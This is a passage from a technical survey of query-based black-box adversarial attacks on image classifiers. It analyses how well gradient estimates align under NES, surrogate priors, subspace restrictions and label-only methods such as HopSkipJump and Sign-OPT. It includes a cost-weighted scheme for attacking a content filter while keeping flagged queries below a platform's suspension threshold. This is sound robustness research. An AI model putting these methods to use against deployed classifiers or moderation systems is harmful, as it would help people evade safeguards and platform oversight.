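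Raw squared error is again misleading for an attacker who normalises the step, because while q is small, nearly all of the gap between averaging and least squares is a difference in length. Lin and colleagues in effect correct for this, since the step size they derive for averaging is q/(D + q + 1) times the one for least squares. They also note that the two estimates point in nearly the same direction when D is much larger than q. Overlap between probes starts to matter when q is a sizeable fraction of D. With 1,000 probes on CIFAR-10, for example, removing the overlap raises the cosine from 0.50 to 0.57.

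### In what sense is NES optimal?

Ilyas and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about NES in *Prior Convictions*. They treat each finite difference as a linear equation in which the inner product of the unknown gradient with a known direction equals a measured number. With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit, and minimum-norm least squares gives the shortest one.

Write the probes as the rows of a matrix A, scaled to a length of about one, so that the measurements are y = Ag. The two estimates are then

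- NES: Aᵀy
- least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

The entries of AAᵀ are the inner products of the probes. In high dimensions, a few random probes are almost orthogonal, so AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the two estimates are nearly the same.

Their theorem bounds how far the inner product with g can differ between the two methods, but the bounds are weak. For D = 300,000 and 100 queries, the limit is 1.25‖g‖², which rules nothing out because the least-squares inner product can't exceed ‖g‖² and the NES one can't be negative. With 10 queries, the limit is 0.5‖g‖², about 15,000 times the typical inner product. The equivalence still holds, and the formulas for squared alignment show it better. At D = 300,000 and q = 100, q/(D + q − 1) and q/D differ by 0.03%.

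Ilyas and colleagues base their claim that least squares is optimal on two results. If there are as many probes as inputs and the measurements contain Gaussian noise, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. If there are far fewer probes, it has the lowest variance among estimators that reproduce every measurement exactly, according to a 1994 theorem by Ron Meir.

The limit follows more directly if g is equally likely to point in any direction. The probes measure only the part of g inside the space they span, so a guess about the rest is as likely to hurt as to help. The best possible estimate is therefore the projection of g onto that space, and its mean squared cosine with g is q/D. Choosing later probes based on earlier results doesn't help, because the unmeasured part is still equally likely to point in any remaining direction.

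These results all assume that the attacker knows nothing about g, an assumption that Ilyas and colleagues state and then drop. Real gradients are partly predictable from neighbouring pixels and from earlier steps, and an attacker who uses such priors can get better alignment than the curve gives for the same number of queries. Compressed sensing can recover a sparse vector from far fewer than D measurements, but Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in the pixel, wavelet or principal component bases when they examined 5,000 ImageNet gradients of Inception-v3.

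### The smoothing radius

So far each probe has measured g · u exactly. On a curved loss, a one-sided difference with a unit-length probe gives

(f(x + s u) − f(x)) / s ≈ g · u + (s/2) · h

where h is the second derivative of the loss along u. A large radius s therefore brings in curvature, while a small one leaves the estimate exposed to rounding and noise, as noted earlier. If each answer can be off by η, the quotient can be off by 2η/s. The sum of the two errors, sh/2 + 2η/s (taking h as positive), is smallest at s = 2√(η/h). The attacker knows neither η nor h and so can't compute this best radius. In a paired difference the h terms cancel, and the remaining curvature error shrinks with s² instead of s.

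These errors compete with a weak signal. The directional derivative along a random unit vector has a typical size of only ‖g‖/√D. Suppose the error has a mean square ρ times that of the signal and is unrelated to the signal's sign, as random noise is, and as the h term is too, since it takes the same value for u and −u. Repeating the derivation with this error added gives a squared alignment of

q / ((1 + ρ)D + q − 1)

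An error as large as the signal (ρ = 1) doubles the number of probes needed to reach a given cosine. Defenders who add noise to a model's scores rely on the same effect.

With a more irregular loss, part of the curvature error remains however many probes are averaged. *Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2020) bounds the raw squared error by a sum of several terms. One is proportional to 1 + D/q and falls as the attacker adds probes. Another contains s²L²D²/4, where L limits how fast the gradient can change, and remains however large q is. This is a worst-case bound, so it gives little information about the error on a particular network.

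For measured effects, there is Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*. Hayes ran targeted PGD attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images of 299 by 299 pixels, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a cap of a million queries. The note does not name the classifier. Each probe shifted every pixel value up or down by exactly the radius:

| Radius | One-sided: success | One-sided: median queries | Paired: success | Paired: median queries |
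|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.88% | 50,206 | 100% | 14,586 |
| 0.001 | 91.59% | 23,816 | 100% | 17,442 |
| 0.0001 | 99.89% | 10,244 | 100% | 19,916 |

The pattern fits the analysis, though Hayes did not measure cosines. One-sided differences do badly at the largest radius, where the effect of curvature should be greatest, but paired differences do not. At the smallest radius, the one-sided attack needs 51% as many queries as the paired one, which is about what we would expect when each gradient estimate takes q + 1 queries instead of 2q. The paired attack also needs fewer queries as the radius grows, which the formulas don't explain. Perhaps the slope over a longer distance is a better guide for a step of finite size.

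Jansen, by contrast, found that the radius made no difference to either kind, even at shifts of about 0.05 per pixel. Those attacks were untargeted and run on a three-layer MNIST network with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and at most 5,000 queries. They may have been easy enough to succeed with degraded estimates.

Hayes's best one-sided setting also requires a model that accepts unrounded pixel values. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, 0.0039 apart, so a shift of 0.001 from a stored value rounds back to that value. A shift of 0.01 survives rounding, but the one-sided attack failed nine times out of ten at that radius. An attacker who must submit image files therefore has a good reason to use paired queries, despite the extra queries they require. Sun and colleagues, whose paired attack on DeepSeek-OCR faced the same rounding, chose Gaussian probes over unit-length ones so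 that each pixel would move far enough.

### Measured cosines

Few studies test the formula directly on image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues plot the cosine against the total number of queries in an attack, but NES computes each estimate from scratch, so the formula predicts that the cosine will stay constant throughout the attack. It should be at most 0.019 for their l-infinity attack, which uses 100 samples per step, and at most 0.006 for their l2 attack, which uses 10.

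Sahu and colleagues report MNIST cosines of about 0.3 with 40 queries and 0.2 with 200. The formula gives at most 0.22 and 0.45, so the measured cosine is above the formula's maximum with 40 queries and well below it with 200. This isn't a clean test, because their method uses a prior and they may have compared sign vectors. Still, the cosine fell as queries increased, so the formula shouldn't be assumed to predict alignment for every attack.

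*An Educated Guess* (2026) measures alignment for gradients with respect to a network's weights, not its input. It compares several zeroth-order estimates with backpropagation, layer by layer. Its "spectral" estimators use orders of magnitude fewer passes through the network than there are weights, yet they often align with the backpropagated gradient far better than that number of passes would suggest. Weight gradients have structure that input gradients may lack, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to attacks.

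## How much can prior information improve an estimate at the same query cost?

A good prior can be worth thousands of queries. A prior is any information about the likely direction of g that the attacker has before making the current queries. It can come from the previous step of the attack, the similarity of neighbouring pixels, or the attacker's own surrogate model. On Inception-v3, a starting vector whose cosine with g is 0.1 is as well aligned with g as an estimate from about 2,700 random probes. A cosine of 0.02 matches about 107 probes. The formula q/(D + q − 1) applies to an attacker with no prior.

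### The previous step's gradient

PGD moves the image a little at a time, so the gradient should not change much between steps. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Prior Convictions* by computing the true gradient at every step of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They were still clearly correlated when a single step had an l2 length of 4, a typical limit for the whole perturbation.

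The attacker doesn't have the previous gradient, though, only an estimate of it. If that estimate had a cosine of 0.019 with the old gradient, its cosine with the new one is about 0.9 × 0.019, or 0.017. The benefit comes from adding new probes to the old estimate instead of throwing it away. When two vectors are nearly perpendicular and have cosines c₁ and c₂ with g, the best weighted sum of them has a squared cosine of about c₁² + c₂². Each step therefore keeps 81% of the old squared cosine and adds what the new probes contribute:

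new squared cosine ≈ 0.81 · old squared cosine + q/D

The squared cosine levels off at (q/D)/0.19, or about 5.3 times q/D. With 100 probes per step on Inception-v3, the cosine rises from 0.019 to about 0.044 without extra queries. This calculation is rough because it assumes the change in the gradient is unrelated to the old estimate, even though the image has just moved along that estimate.

The bandit method of Ilyas and colleagues accumulates probes in this way. It keeps a running vector w. In each round, it draws a random direction u and queries the model at x + s(w + δu) and x + s(w − δu), for a small constant δ. If the loss is linear, the contribution of w cancels and the difference between the two answers gives g · u. The method uses this to adjust w along u, then moves the image along w. In plots averaged over 100 images, w had a higher cosine with the true gradient than the NES estimate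 did. The l2 version never reduces the weight of old probes, although the calculation above suggests multiplying that weight by 0.9 at each step.

### Neighbouring pixels

Ilyas and colleagues tested how similar the gradient entries of neighbouring pixels are. They took the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, divided each colour channel into square tiles, and replaced every entry with the average over its tile. They report that the tiled gradient kept a "relatively high" cosine similarity with the original even when the tiles were large. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per tile instead of one per pixel, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of k² for tiles k pixels wide. Their attacks used tiles six pixels wide, which reduces the 268,203 unknowns for Inception-v3 to about 7,500.

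The benefit depends on how much of the gradient survives the averaging. Suppose that all probes lie in a d-dimensional subspace, such as the set of images that are constant on each tile. Split g into a part g_T inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and let A² be the share of the squared length that lies inside:

A² = ‖g_T‖² / ‖g‖²

Any probe u in the subspace is perpendicular to the outside part, so g · u = g_T · u. The answers to the queries contain no information about the rest of g, and the attacker is in effect estimating g_T in d dimensions. By the earlier formula, the squared alignment with g_T is q/(d + q − 1). To get the squared alignment with g, replace ‖g_T‖² in the denominator of the definition with ‖g‖², which multiplies the result by A²:

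squared alignment = A² · q/(d + q − 1)

Cheng and colleagues obtain the same expression from their general theorem. In the tiling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues plotted the cosine between g and its average over tiles. Averaging over tiles projects g onto the tile-constant images, and the cosine between a vector and its projection is the projection's length divided by the vector's, so the plotted cosine equals A.

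The restriction helps if A² exceeds (d + q − 1)/(D + q − 1). With d = 7,500, q = 50 and D = 268,203, this threshold is about 0.028, almost exactly d/D. A subspace chosen without regard to the gradient would have an A² of d/D on average, so the tiles only need to do slightly better than chance. The random groups of pixels that Bhagoji and colleagues used should do no better than chance on this measure if the gradient's entries average about zero.

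If the tiles contain half of the squared gradient (A² = 0.5), 50 probes give a cosine of about 0.058 instead of 0.014. Reaching 0.058 without the tiles would take about 890 probes. Even if the tiles contained all of the squared gradient (A² = 1), the cosine would be only 0.081, because 50 probes are few compared with 7,500 unknowns.

The drawback is that the estimate has no component outside the subspace, so its cosine with g can never exceed A, however many queries are used. If A² is 0.05, the cosine is at most 0.22, and unrestricted probes do better once a single estimate uses more than about 6,200 of them. If A² is 0.5, they do better only above about 253,000 probes. An attacker with 10,000 queries for the whole attack is therefore unlikely to lose anything by using tiles, unless the tiles capture very little of the gradient.

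### Biasing the probes towards a surrogate's gradient

A surrogate's gradient takes no queries, because the attacker computes it by backpropagation. Let v be that gradient scaled to length one, and let α be the cosine of the angle between v and g. If α is negative, the attacker can reverse v, so assume α is positive.

Using v alone is a transfer attack, and the attacker has no way to correct it if the surrogate is wrong. Cheng and colleagues instead proposed the prior-guided random gradient-free method, P-RGF, which tilts each random probe towards v:

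u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each probe has length one and a cosine similarity of √λ with v. With λ = 1/D, the probes favour no direction on average, and with λ = 1 they all equal v. The rest of the method is unchanged.

For these probes, their theorem gives

squared alignment = m² / [(1 − 1/q) · n + m/q]

m = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1)

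n = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)²

As a fraction of ‖g‖², m is the average squared slope along one probe, and n is the squared length of the vector that the estimate averages to. Setting λ = 1/D recovers q/(D + q − 1), and setting λ = 1 gives α². Cheng and colleagues then maximised the expression over λ. The best weight is 0 if α² is at most 1/(D + 2q − 2) and 1 if α² is at least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2). Between those limits it is

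λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1)

The weight rises with α² and, if the surrogate is better than a random direction, falls with q, because an attacker with more probes needs the surrogate less. For D = 268,203 and q = 50, the lower limit is a cosine of 0.0019, the chance level, and the upper limit is 0.019. If the surrogate's cosine is 0.0137, about the same as that of an estimate from 50 random probes, λ* is 0.02 and each probe has a cosine of 0.14 with v. The resulting estimate has a cosine of 0.0157, slightly better than either source alone.

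Cheng and colleagues tested this with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. With a well-chosen fixed λ, the combined estimate had a higher average cosine with the true gradient than unbiased probes or the surrogate's gradient alone. Recomputing λ* as the attack proceeded did better than any fixed value. The surrogate's cosine fell during the attack, and λ* fell with it, while the combined estimate's cosine stayed above the surrogate's. A λ tuned for the first few steps would have weighted the surrogate too heavily later.

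### Estimating the cosine without seeing the gradient

The attacker needs α to choose the weight, and α is a cosine with a gradient that the attacker can't see. But a cosine is a single number, and it takes far fewer queries to estimate than the gradient's direction does. Write it as

α = (g · v) / ‖g‖

The numerator is the slope along v, which takes one query besides the one at x. For the denominator, the attacker draws S random unit vectors w₁, …, w_S and measures the slope along each. The squared slope along a random direction averages ‖g‖²/D, so

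‖g‖ ≈ √[(D/S) · Σ (g · wₛ)²]

Cheng and colleagues used S = 10. If the slopes are accurate, the typical error in ‖g‖ is about 22%, since ten squared slopes vary roughly like ten squared Gaussian numbers. This error hardly depends on D, so ten probes give a usable estimate of g's length even in 268,203 dimensions, although they give almost no information about its direction. The length changes slowly during an attack, so Cheng and colleagues estimated it only once every ten steps. Measuring the surrogate's quality therefore adds about two queries per step on average.

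The same calculation works for any vector, including the attacker's finished estimate. The gradient norm ‖g‖ is the steepest slope available to an l2 attack, so an attacker who has estimated it knows roughly what fraction of the best possible gain a step achieves. This fraction is a version of the quality measure that a researcher would compute by backpropagation.

The attacker can also estimate A, the quality of a subspace. Random probes inside the subspace give the length of g_T in the same way, with d in place of D, and dividing by ‖g‖ gives A. Cheng and colleagues used this estimate to combine tiles with a surrogate. Their formula uses only the surrogate once α² reaches A²(2q − 1)/d. If the tiles contain half of the gradient's squared length, d is 7,500 and q is 50, this happens at a cosine of about 0.081, compared with 0.019 without tiles. The threshold is higher because queries in a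 smaller space are more informative, so the surrogate has to be better to replace them.

### Why P-RGF stops using queries at a cosine of 0.019

A cosine of 0.019 is a very poor match, and it seems odd that an attacker should stop querying the model and follow the surrogate at that point. The reason lies in how P-RGF mixes the surrogate's gradient into every probe. The slope along one probe is

g · u = √λ · (g · v) + √(1 − λ) · (g · r)

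The attacker observes only this sum and multiplies the whole probe by it, including the random part r. But the weight on r should depend on its own slope, g · r. The term with g · v adds noise because it doesn't depend on whether r points uphill. When α is 0.019, g · v is about ten times as large as a typical g · r. This noise gets worse as the surrogate improves, until leaving out the random parts gives a better estimate than including them.

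Measuring the surrogate's direction separately avoids the problem. The attacker makes one query along v and then uses q probes r₁, …, r_q that are perpendicular to v and to one another. The estimate is

ĝ = (g · v) v + Σ (g · rᵢ) rᵢ

which is the projection of g onto the span of the prior and the probes. Each direction now gets exactly its own slope as its weight. The squared cosine is α² from the surrogate plus, on average, a fraction q/(D − 1) of what remains:

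mean squared cosine = α² + (1 − α²) · q/(D − 1)

Every additional probe improves the estimate, whatever α is. The attacker doesn't need to estimate α, because the measured slopes set the weights. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* uses this kind of projection in label-only attacks.

The table compares the two approaches for D = 268,203 and q = 50, using the square root of either the squared alignment or the mean squared cosine. Without a prior, 50 random probes give a value of 0.0137.

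| Surrogate's cosine | P-RGF with the best weight | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.010 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.0137 | 0.0157 | 0.0193 |
| 0.020 | 0.0200 | 0.0242 |
| 0.050 | 0.0500 | 0.0518 |
| 0.100 | 0.1000 | 0.1009 |

Projection is never worse, but its advantage is largest when the surrogate and the probes are about equally good. With a surrogate cosine of 0.02, 50 probes raise the cosine by about a fifth. With a surrogate cosine of 0.1, they raise it by less than 1%, and an attacker with a limited query budget would do better to step along the surrogate gradient and save the queries. P-RGF's cut-off does save them, but the formula for λ* maximizes the accuracy that this sampling scheme can achieve with q probes, without weighing accuracy against the number of queries.

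Cheng and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the two sources apart. It computes an ordinary estimate from unbiased probes, scales it to length one, and averages it with v. The best weight on v is approximately

α / (α + β), where β = √(q/(D + q − 1))

The weight is always below 1, so the probes always contribute to the estimate. When q is much smaller than D, the estimate is nearly as good as the projection, because the two squared cosines are again added together.

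In the experiments, however, the averaging variant skipped the probes whenever the weight on v reached 0.41, to save queries. With q = 50, that weight corresponds to a surrogate cosine of only about 0.0097, and including the probes would have raised the estimate's cosine to about 0.017. The variant thus stopped querying even earlier than P-RGF, but this was a deliberate sacrifice of accuracy.

### Surrogates for adversarially trained models

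The improvement from a surrogate's gradient depends on how closely it matches the target's. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, affects this match. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's cross-entropy loss gradients on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, then averaged it over the images for every pair of models. Adversarially trained targets had higher gradient similarity with adversarially trained surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the two robust models differed greatly in architecture and size.

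Their transfer attacks show the same pattern. The main surrogates were two versions of one network, WideResNet-101-2, one with ordinary and one with robust training. The targets included Swin-L, a large transformer with strong adversarial training, and an undefended ResNet-50. The perturbation limit was 4/255 in the l-infinity norm. These are the success rates of GHOST, an attack that randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections to imitate a collection of different models:

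| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 0.53% | 8.16% |

Averaged over all the attacks tested, robust surrogates raised success by 6.42 percentage points over ordinary ones against robust targets, while ordinary surrogates did better by 35.19 points against the undefended ResNet-50. Success rates are only indirect evidence about cosines, but these agree with the measured similarities. They also show that choosing a better surrogate has limits, since the highest success rate against Swin-L was still only about 12.5%.

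An ordinary surrogate is therefore likely to be a weaker prior against an adversarially trained model than against an ordinary one, but it may still be worth using. With an input the size of Inception-v3's, a prior with a cosine of 0.02 is worth more than 100 random probes, even though 0.02 looks almost the same as 0.00 in a similarity matrix. An attacker who relies on transfer alone has to guess which kind of surrogate suits the target, and Djilani and colleagues recommend choosing according to how robust the target appears to be. An attacker who can query scores can instead measure how well each surrogate suits the target, which takes one query per additional surrogate once ‖g‖ is known.

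That test is worth repeating during the attack, because the surrogate that matches best at the start may not match best later. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients at unperturbed dataset images, but Cheng and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between their surrogate's gradient and the target's fell as the attack went on.

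## What does alignment mean when the model returns only a label?

When the model returns only a label, the attacker can't measure how fast the loss rises along a probe direction. Depending on the attack, the estimate approximates the normal to the decision boundary, the gradient of the distance to that boundary with respect to the search direction, or the signs of the loss gradient at the original image. These are different vectors, so cosine similarities to different targets aren't directly comparable.

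### What takes the place of the loss gradient

Label-only attacks usually start with an image that the model already mislabels, even if it looks very different from the original, and then reduce the difference. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary, where the predicted label switches. Let S be the highest wrong-class score minus the right class's score. S is zero on the boundary, and the attacker sees only its sign. At a boundary point, the gradient of S is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the mislabelled region. Scaled to length one, this gradient is the boundary normal, n, which HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) estimates.

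Sign-OPT, from the same year, works with a search direction θ of length one and the distance r(θ) from the original image to the boundary along it. It estimates the gradient of r and turns θ the opposite way. The two targets are related. Turning θ by a small dθ moves the boundary point by r dθ + θ dr, and S must stay at zero there, so n · (r dθ + θ dr) = 0. Solving for dr gives

∇r = −r · n⊥ / (n · θ)

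where n⊥ is the part of n perpendicular to θ.

At the boundary point nearest to the original image, n and θ are parallel and ∇r is zero, so a high cosine with n is easy to misread. Suppose the angle between n and θ has shrunk to 10 degrees late in an attack. The attacker already knows θ, which has a cosine of 0.985 with n. But θ is orthogonal to ∇r, so it doesn't show which way to turn.

One of HopSkipJump's guarantees bounds the angle between the current perturbation and the normal to the decision boundary. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) restates it as follows: after t steps, the cosine of this angle is at least 1 − c/tᵐ, for some constant c and an m between 0 and ½. This guarantee describes how the attack converges, not how accurate each gradient estimate is.

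### Averaging yes-or-no answers

To estimate the normal at a boundary point x_b, HopSkipJump draws q random directions uᵢ of length one and queries the model at x_b + s uᵢ. The answer φᵢ is +1 if the model mislabels that image and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is

(1/q) · Σ φᵢ uᵢ

If the boundary is flat around x_b, φᵢ is the sign of n · uᵢ. The formula is then the random gradient-free estimate with each slope replaced by its sign, so a probe that barely crosses the boundary counts as much as one perpendicular to it. In the earlier three-input example, weighting the three probes equally would lower the cosine from 0.81 to 0.57.

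In high dimensions the loss is smaller. Take orthogonal probes. The sum Σ φᵢ uᵢ has length √q, and its inner product with n is the sum of the absolute values |n · uᵢ|. Each of these averages about √(2/(πD)), so

expected cosine ≈ √(2q/(πD))

With q probes in D dimensions, exact slopes would give a cosine of about √(q/D). Signs give about 80% of that, so the attacker needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many probes to reach the same cosine. For 200 probes on CIFAR-10, the expected cosine is 0.204 with signs and 0.255 with exact slopes. The far larger query counts of label-only attacks must therefore have other causes, such as having to start from a heavily altered image.

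Salmani and colleagues get the same value for independent probes, assuming the boundary is flat over the probed region. Their approximation leaves out overlap between probes and exceeds 1 when q is above πD/2, so it holds only when q is far below D.

HopSkipJump's guarantee for the estimate itself is that its average over all draws tends towards the direction of n as s shrinks to zero, provided that the gradient of S changes smoothly. For curvature to be negligible, s must be well below 2‖∇S‖/(L√D), where L limits how fast the gradient can change. This is because curvature can shift S by up to Ls²/2 over one probe, while the gradient typically changes S by only s‖∇S‖/√D.

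### Probing away from the boundary

The halving search never lands exactly on the boundary, and in high dimensions a small miss matters. For an input the size of Inception-v3's, a random probe of length s typically moves only s/518 towards or away from the boundary. If the centre of the probes lies 0.01s inside the mislabelled region, its distance from the boundary is about five times that typical movement, so practically every answer is "mislabelled" and the attacker learns almost nothing.

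If the point is only slightly off the boundary, the probes return both answers, but in unequal numbers. On a flat boundary, this doesn't bias the average direction, but it makes each estimate noisier. If 90% of the answers are +1, the estimate is mostly the unweighted sum of the probes, which points in a random direction. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the mean answer from each φᵢ. If a share p of the answers are +1, their weights become 2(1 − p) and the rest become −2p, so each probe with the rarer answer gets a larger weight in absolute value.

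The correction recovers part of the lost alignment. When q is far below D, the squared cosine is 0.64 q/D if the answers split evenly. If 90% of the answers agree, it falls to 0.12 q/D with the raw answers and 0.34 q/D with the corrected ones. A curved boundary also biases the estimate, because probes centred far from the boundary cross it where its normal points in a different direction, and no reweighting removes this bias.

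### When one answer costs more than the other

Someone attacking a content filter may want fewer flagged queries than unflagged ones. Salmani and colleagues give the example of X, which lets an account make 2,400 posts a day but suspends it after about 5 to 10 violations. We can count each flagged query as c unflagged ones. Probes centred on the boundary get flagged half the time. Earlier "stealthy" attacks did not count unflagged queries at all, and could make about a million of them for every hundred flagged ones.

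Salmani and colleagues instead maximise the expected cosine for a fixed total cost. They move the centre of the probes into the unflagged region and choose the shift and the weights together. The best weights turn out to be proportional to HopSkipJump's corrected ones. For a flat boundary, the squared cosine per unit of cost is then proportional to

e^(−t²) / [p(1 − p) · (c − (c − 1)p)]

where t is the shift divided by the typical movement s/√D, and p, the share of unflagged answers, is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t.

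For c = 100, the squared cosine per unit cost is highest near p = 0.975. A query there adds only 22% as much to the squared cosine as a query at the boundary, but its average cost is 3.5 instead of 50.5. For the same total cost, querying there makes the squared cosine about 3.2 times as large as querying at the boundary does, and the cosine about 1.8 times as large. For c = 2, the best shift raises the cosine by less than 3%.

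The distortions measured by Salmani and colleagues follow this pattern. They attacked 500 ImageNet images and report median l2 distances at a fixed total cost. With c = 100 and a total cost of 150,000, shifted sampling reduced HopSkipJump's distance from 4.66 to 2.49 on one network and from 4.21 to 2.19 on another. Replacing the halving search with one that takes more cautious steps reduced the distances further, to 2.16 and 2.06. With c = 2 and a total cost of 10,000, shifted sampling reduced HopSkipJump's distance only from 2.24 to 2.19 on the first network, and slightly increased the distance for GeoDA, a related attack, from 2.80 to 2.89.

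The attacker shifts the centre along the line from the original image, so the distance gained from the boundary depends on the angle between that line and the boundary's normal, which the attacker doesn't know. Salmani and colleagues guess the angle from a schedule based on HopSkipJump's convergence guarantee, which adds a setting to tune.

### Restricting the probes

Label-only estimates also improve when the probes lie in a smaller space that contains much of the normal. QEBA (2020) added this restriction to HopSkipJump. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues) describes QEBA's subspaces as based on spatial transformations, low frequencies and "intrinsic features". NonLinear-BA (2021) generates probes with a trained network instead of a fixed linear map, and PSBA (2021) looks for the image scale at which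 the restriction helps most.

For a subspace of dimension d that contains a share A² of the normal's squared length, the earlier argument for tiles carries over with the sign penalty:

expected cosine ≈ A · √(2q/(πd))

This assumes a flat boundary and orthogonal probes. With d = 7,500, A² = 0.5 and 50 probes, it gives 0.046, compared with 0.011 for unrestricted probes on Inception-v3. A network that generates probes is nearly linear for small movements, so roughly the same trade-off applies to the space those movements span.

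### Sign-OPT with and without a surrogate

Computing r(θ) exactly takes a binary search, but Sign-OPT needs only one query per probe to tell whether r rises or falls. It turns θ slightly towards u and queries the model at distance r(θ) in the new direction. If the label is still the original one, the boundary is now farther away and the sign is +1; otherwise the sign is −1. The estimate is again the sum of the signed probes.

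*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* derives the expected cosine between this estimate and ∇r, and does the same for two versions that add a surrogate's gradient as a prior. To compute the prior, the attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along θ and backpropagates the surrogate's margin at that point. α is the absolute cosine between the prior and ∇r, and q is the number of directions, including the prior. The derivations assume orthogonal directions, exact signs and exact slopes.

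- Sign-OPT: expected cosine ≈ √(2q/(πD))
- Prior-Sign-OPT, which gives the prior the same weight as any other probe: expected cosine ≈ (1/√q) · [α + (q − 1) · √(1 − α²) · √(2/(π(D − 1)))]
- Prior-OPT, which measures the slopes along the prior and along the combined random probes: mean squared cosine = α² + (1 − α²) · [1 + (2/π)(q − 2)] / (D − 1)

The square roots of 2/(πD) and 2/(π(D − 1)) replace ratios of gamma functions, which they approximate closely at these dimensions. With several surrogates, the attacker first makes the priors orthogonal, and the Prior-OPT formula then uses the sum of their squared cosines.

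For CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) and q = 200, the formulas give these expected cosines:

| Prior's cosine α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.204 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| 0.10 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.226 |
| 0.30 | 0.204 | 0.215 | 0.357 |
| 0.70 | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.715 |

Prior-Sign-OPT beats plain Sign-OPT only while α is between about 0.014 and 0.611. Above that range, adding the prior makes the estimate worse, because the prior is only one of 200 equally weighted directions. Even a perfect prior would give a cosine of only 1/√200, or about 0.07. Prior-OPT avoids this by weighting the prior by its measured slope, which brings the estimate close to the projection described for score-based attacks. Measuring the slope requires binary searches, so each estimate takes more queries.

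Prior-OPT should always win if alignment alone determined the outcome. The table shows mean l2 distortions over 1,000 ImageNet images. The single surrogate is Inception-ResNet-v2 for the target Inception-v4 and ResNet-50 for the vision transformer ViT.

| Target and attack | Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 8.79 | 5.84 | 4.03 |
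| Inception-v4, targeted | 1,000 | 80.4 | 74.6 | 67.3 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | 16.3 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| ViT, untargeted | 1,000 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 42.8 |
| ViT, untargeted | 10,000 | 4.57 | 4.85 | 5.20 |

Prior-OPT leads in the untargeted attack on Inception-v4 and early in the other two, but finishes last in both of those. The formulas don't predict this even for a useless prior, since Prior-OPT should match Sign-OPT once α reaches √(2/(πD)), which is below the chance level. The queries used by the extra searches may be part of the reason. The slopes may also be less exact than the formulas assume, because each is a small difference between two searched distances, divided by a small number. Prior-OPT clips its gradient estimates to limit the oversized values that these differences produce. A better-matched surrogate helps. With the transformer ConViT added, Prior-OPT reached 3.61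 on ViT at 10,000 queries.

An attack can also improve without better gradient estimates. Xu and colleagues combined Prior-OPT's gradient estimator with momentum. Their attack estimates the gradient at a point ahead of the current direction, along the accumulated movement of earlier steps. They report substantially faster convergence than with Prior-OPT's ordinary descent steps.

### Attacks that recover the gradient's signs

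Some label-only attacks under the l-infinity norm never average probes. RayS keeps a vector of +1s and −1s, flips the signs of one block of coordinates at a time, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer, then repeats this with blocks half the size. ADBA, a more recent version, compares pairs of flips and needs fewer searches. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such attacks gradually recover sign(g) at the original image, which is the direction of an FGSM step.

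The paper's first theorem concerns picking the best of many random sign vectors. For an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient on CIFAR-10, the bound requires about 15 trillion vectors. A Gaussian approximation lowers this to about 47 million, whereas averaging yes-or-no answers at a boundary point should reach the same cosine in about 48 probes. A sign-flipping attack therefore has to get its efficiency from the structure of its blocks.

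For RayS with shrinking blocks, Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the agreement with sign(g). Expressed as a cosine, the bound is the mean absolute gradient entry divided by the largest one, minus an allowance for badly chosen blocks. If the mean is 5% of the maximum, the lower bound is at most 0.05, which corresponds to 52.5% of the signs matching. The proof also assumes that flipping a block has a larger effect when the sum of its absolute gradient entries is larger. But to first order, the change in loss depends on the signed sum, in which entries can cancel.

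Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, tries to reduce this cancellation. Its starting vector is the signs of noise whose strength at each spatial frequency matches the variation in the original image. It uses this noise because classifiers tend to be more sensitive at frequencies where images vary more, although on ResNet-50 the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.03 for brightness and above 0.9 for the two colour channels. The search then flips whole runs of equal signs in the starting vector instead of fixed blocks.

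The paper proves that this start has a positive expected agreement with sign(g), but only by assuming that the noise and the gradient are positively correlated. The attacker draws the noise without knowing the gradient, and a draw and its negative are equally likely, so the average agreement is zero. Matching the frequencies can make large cosines of either sign more common, and the attacker can then use queries to pick a draw that reaches the boundary early.

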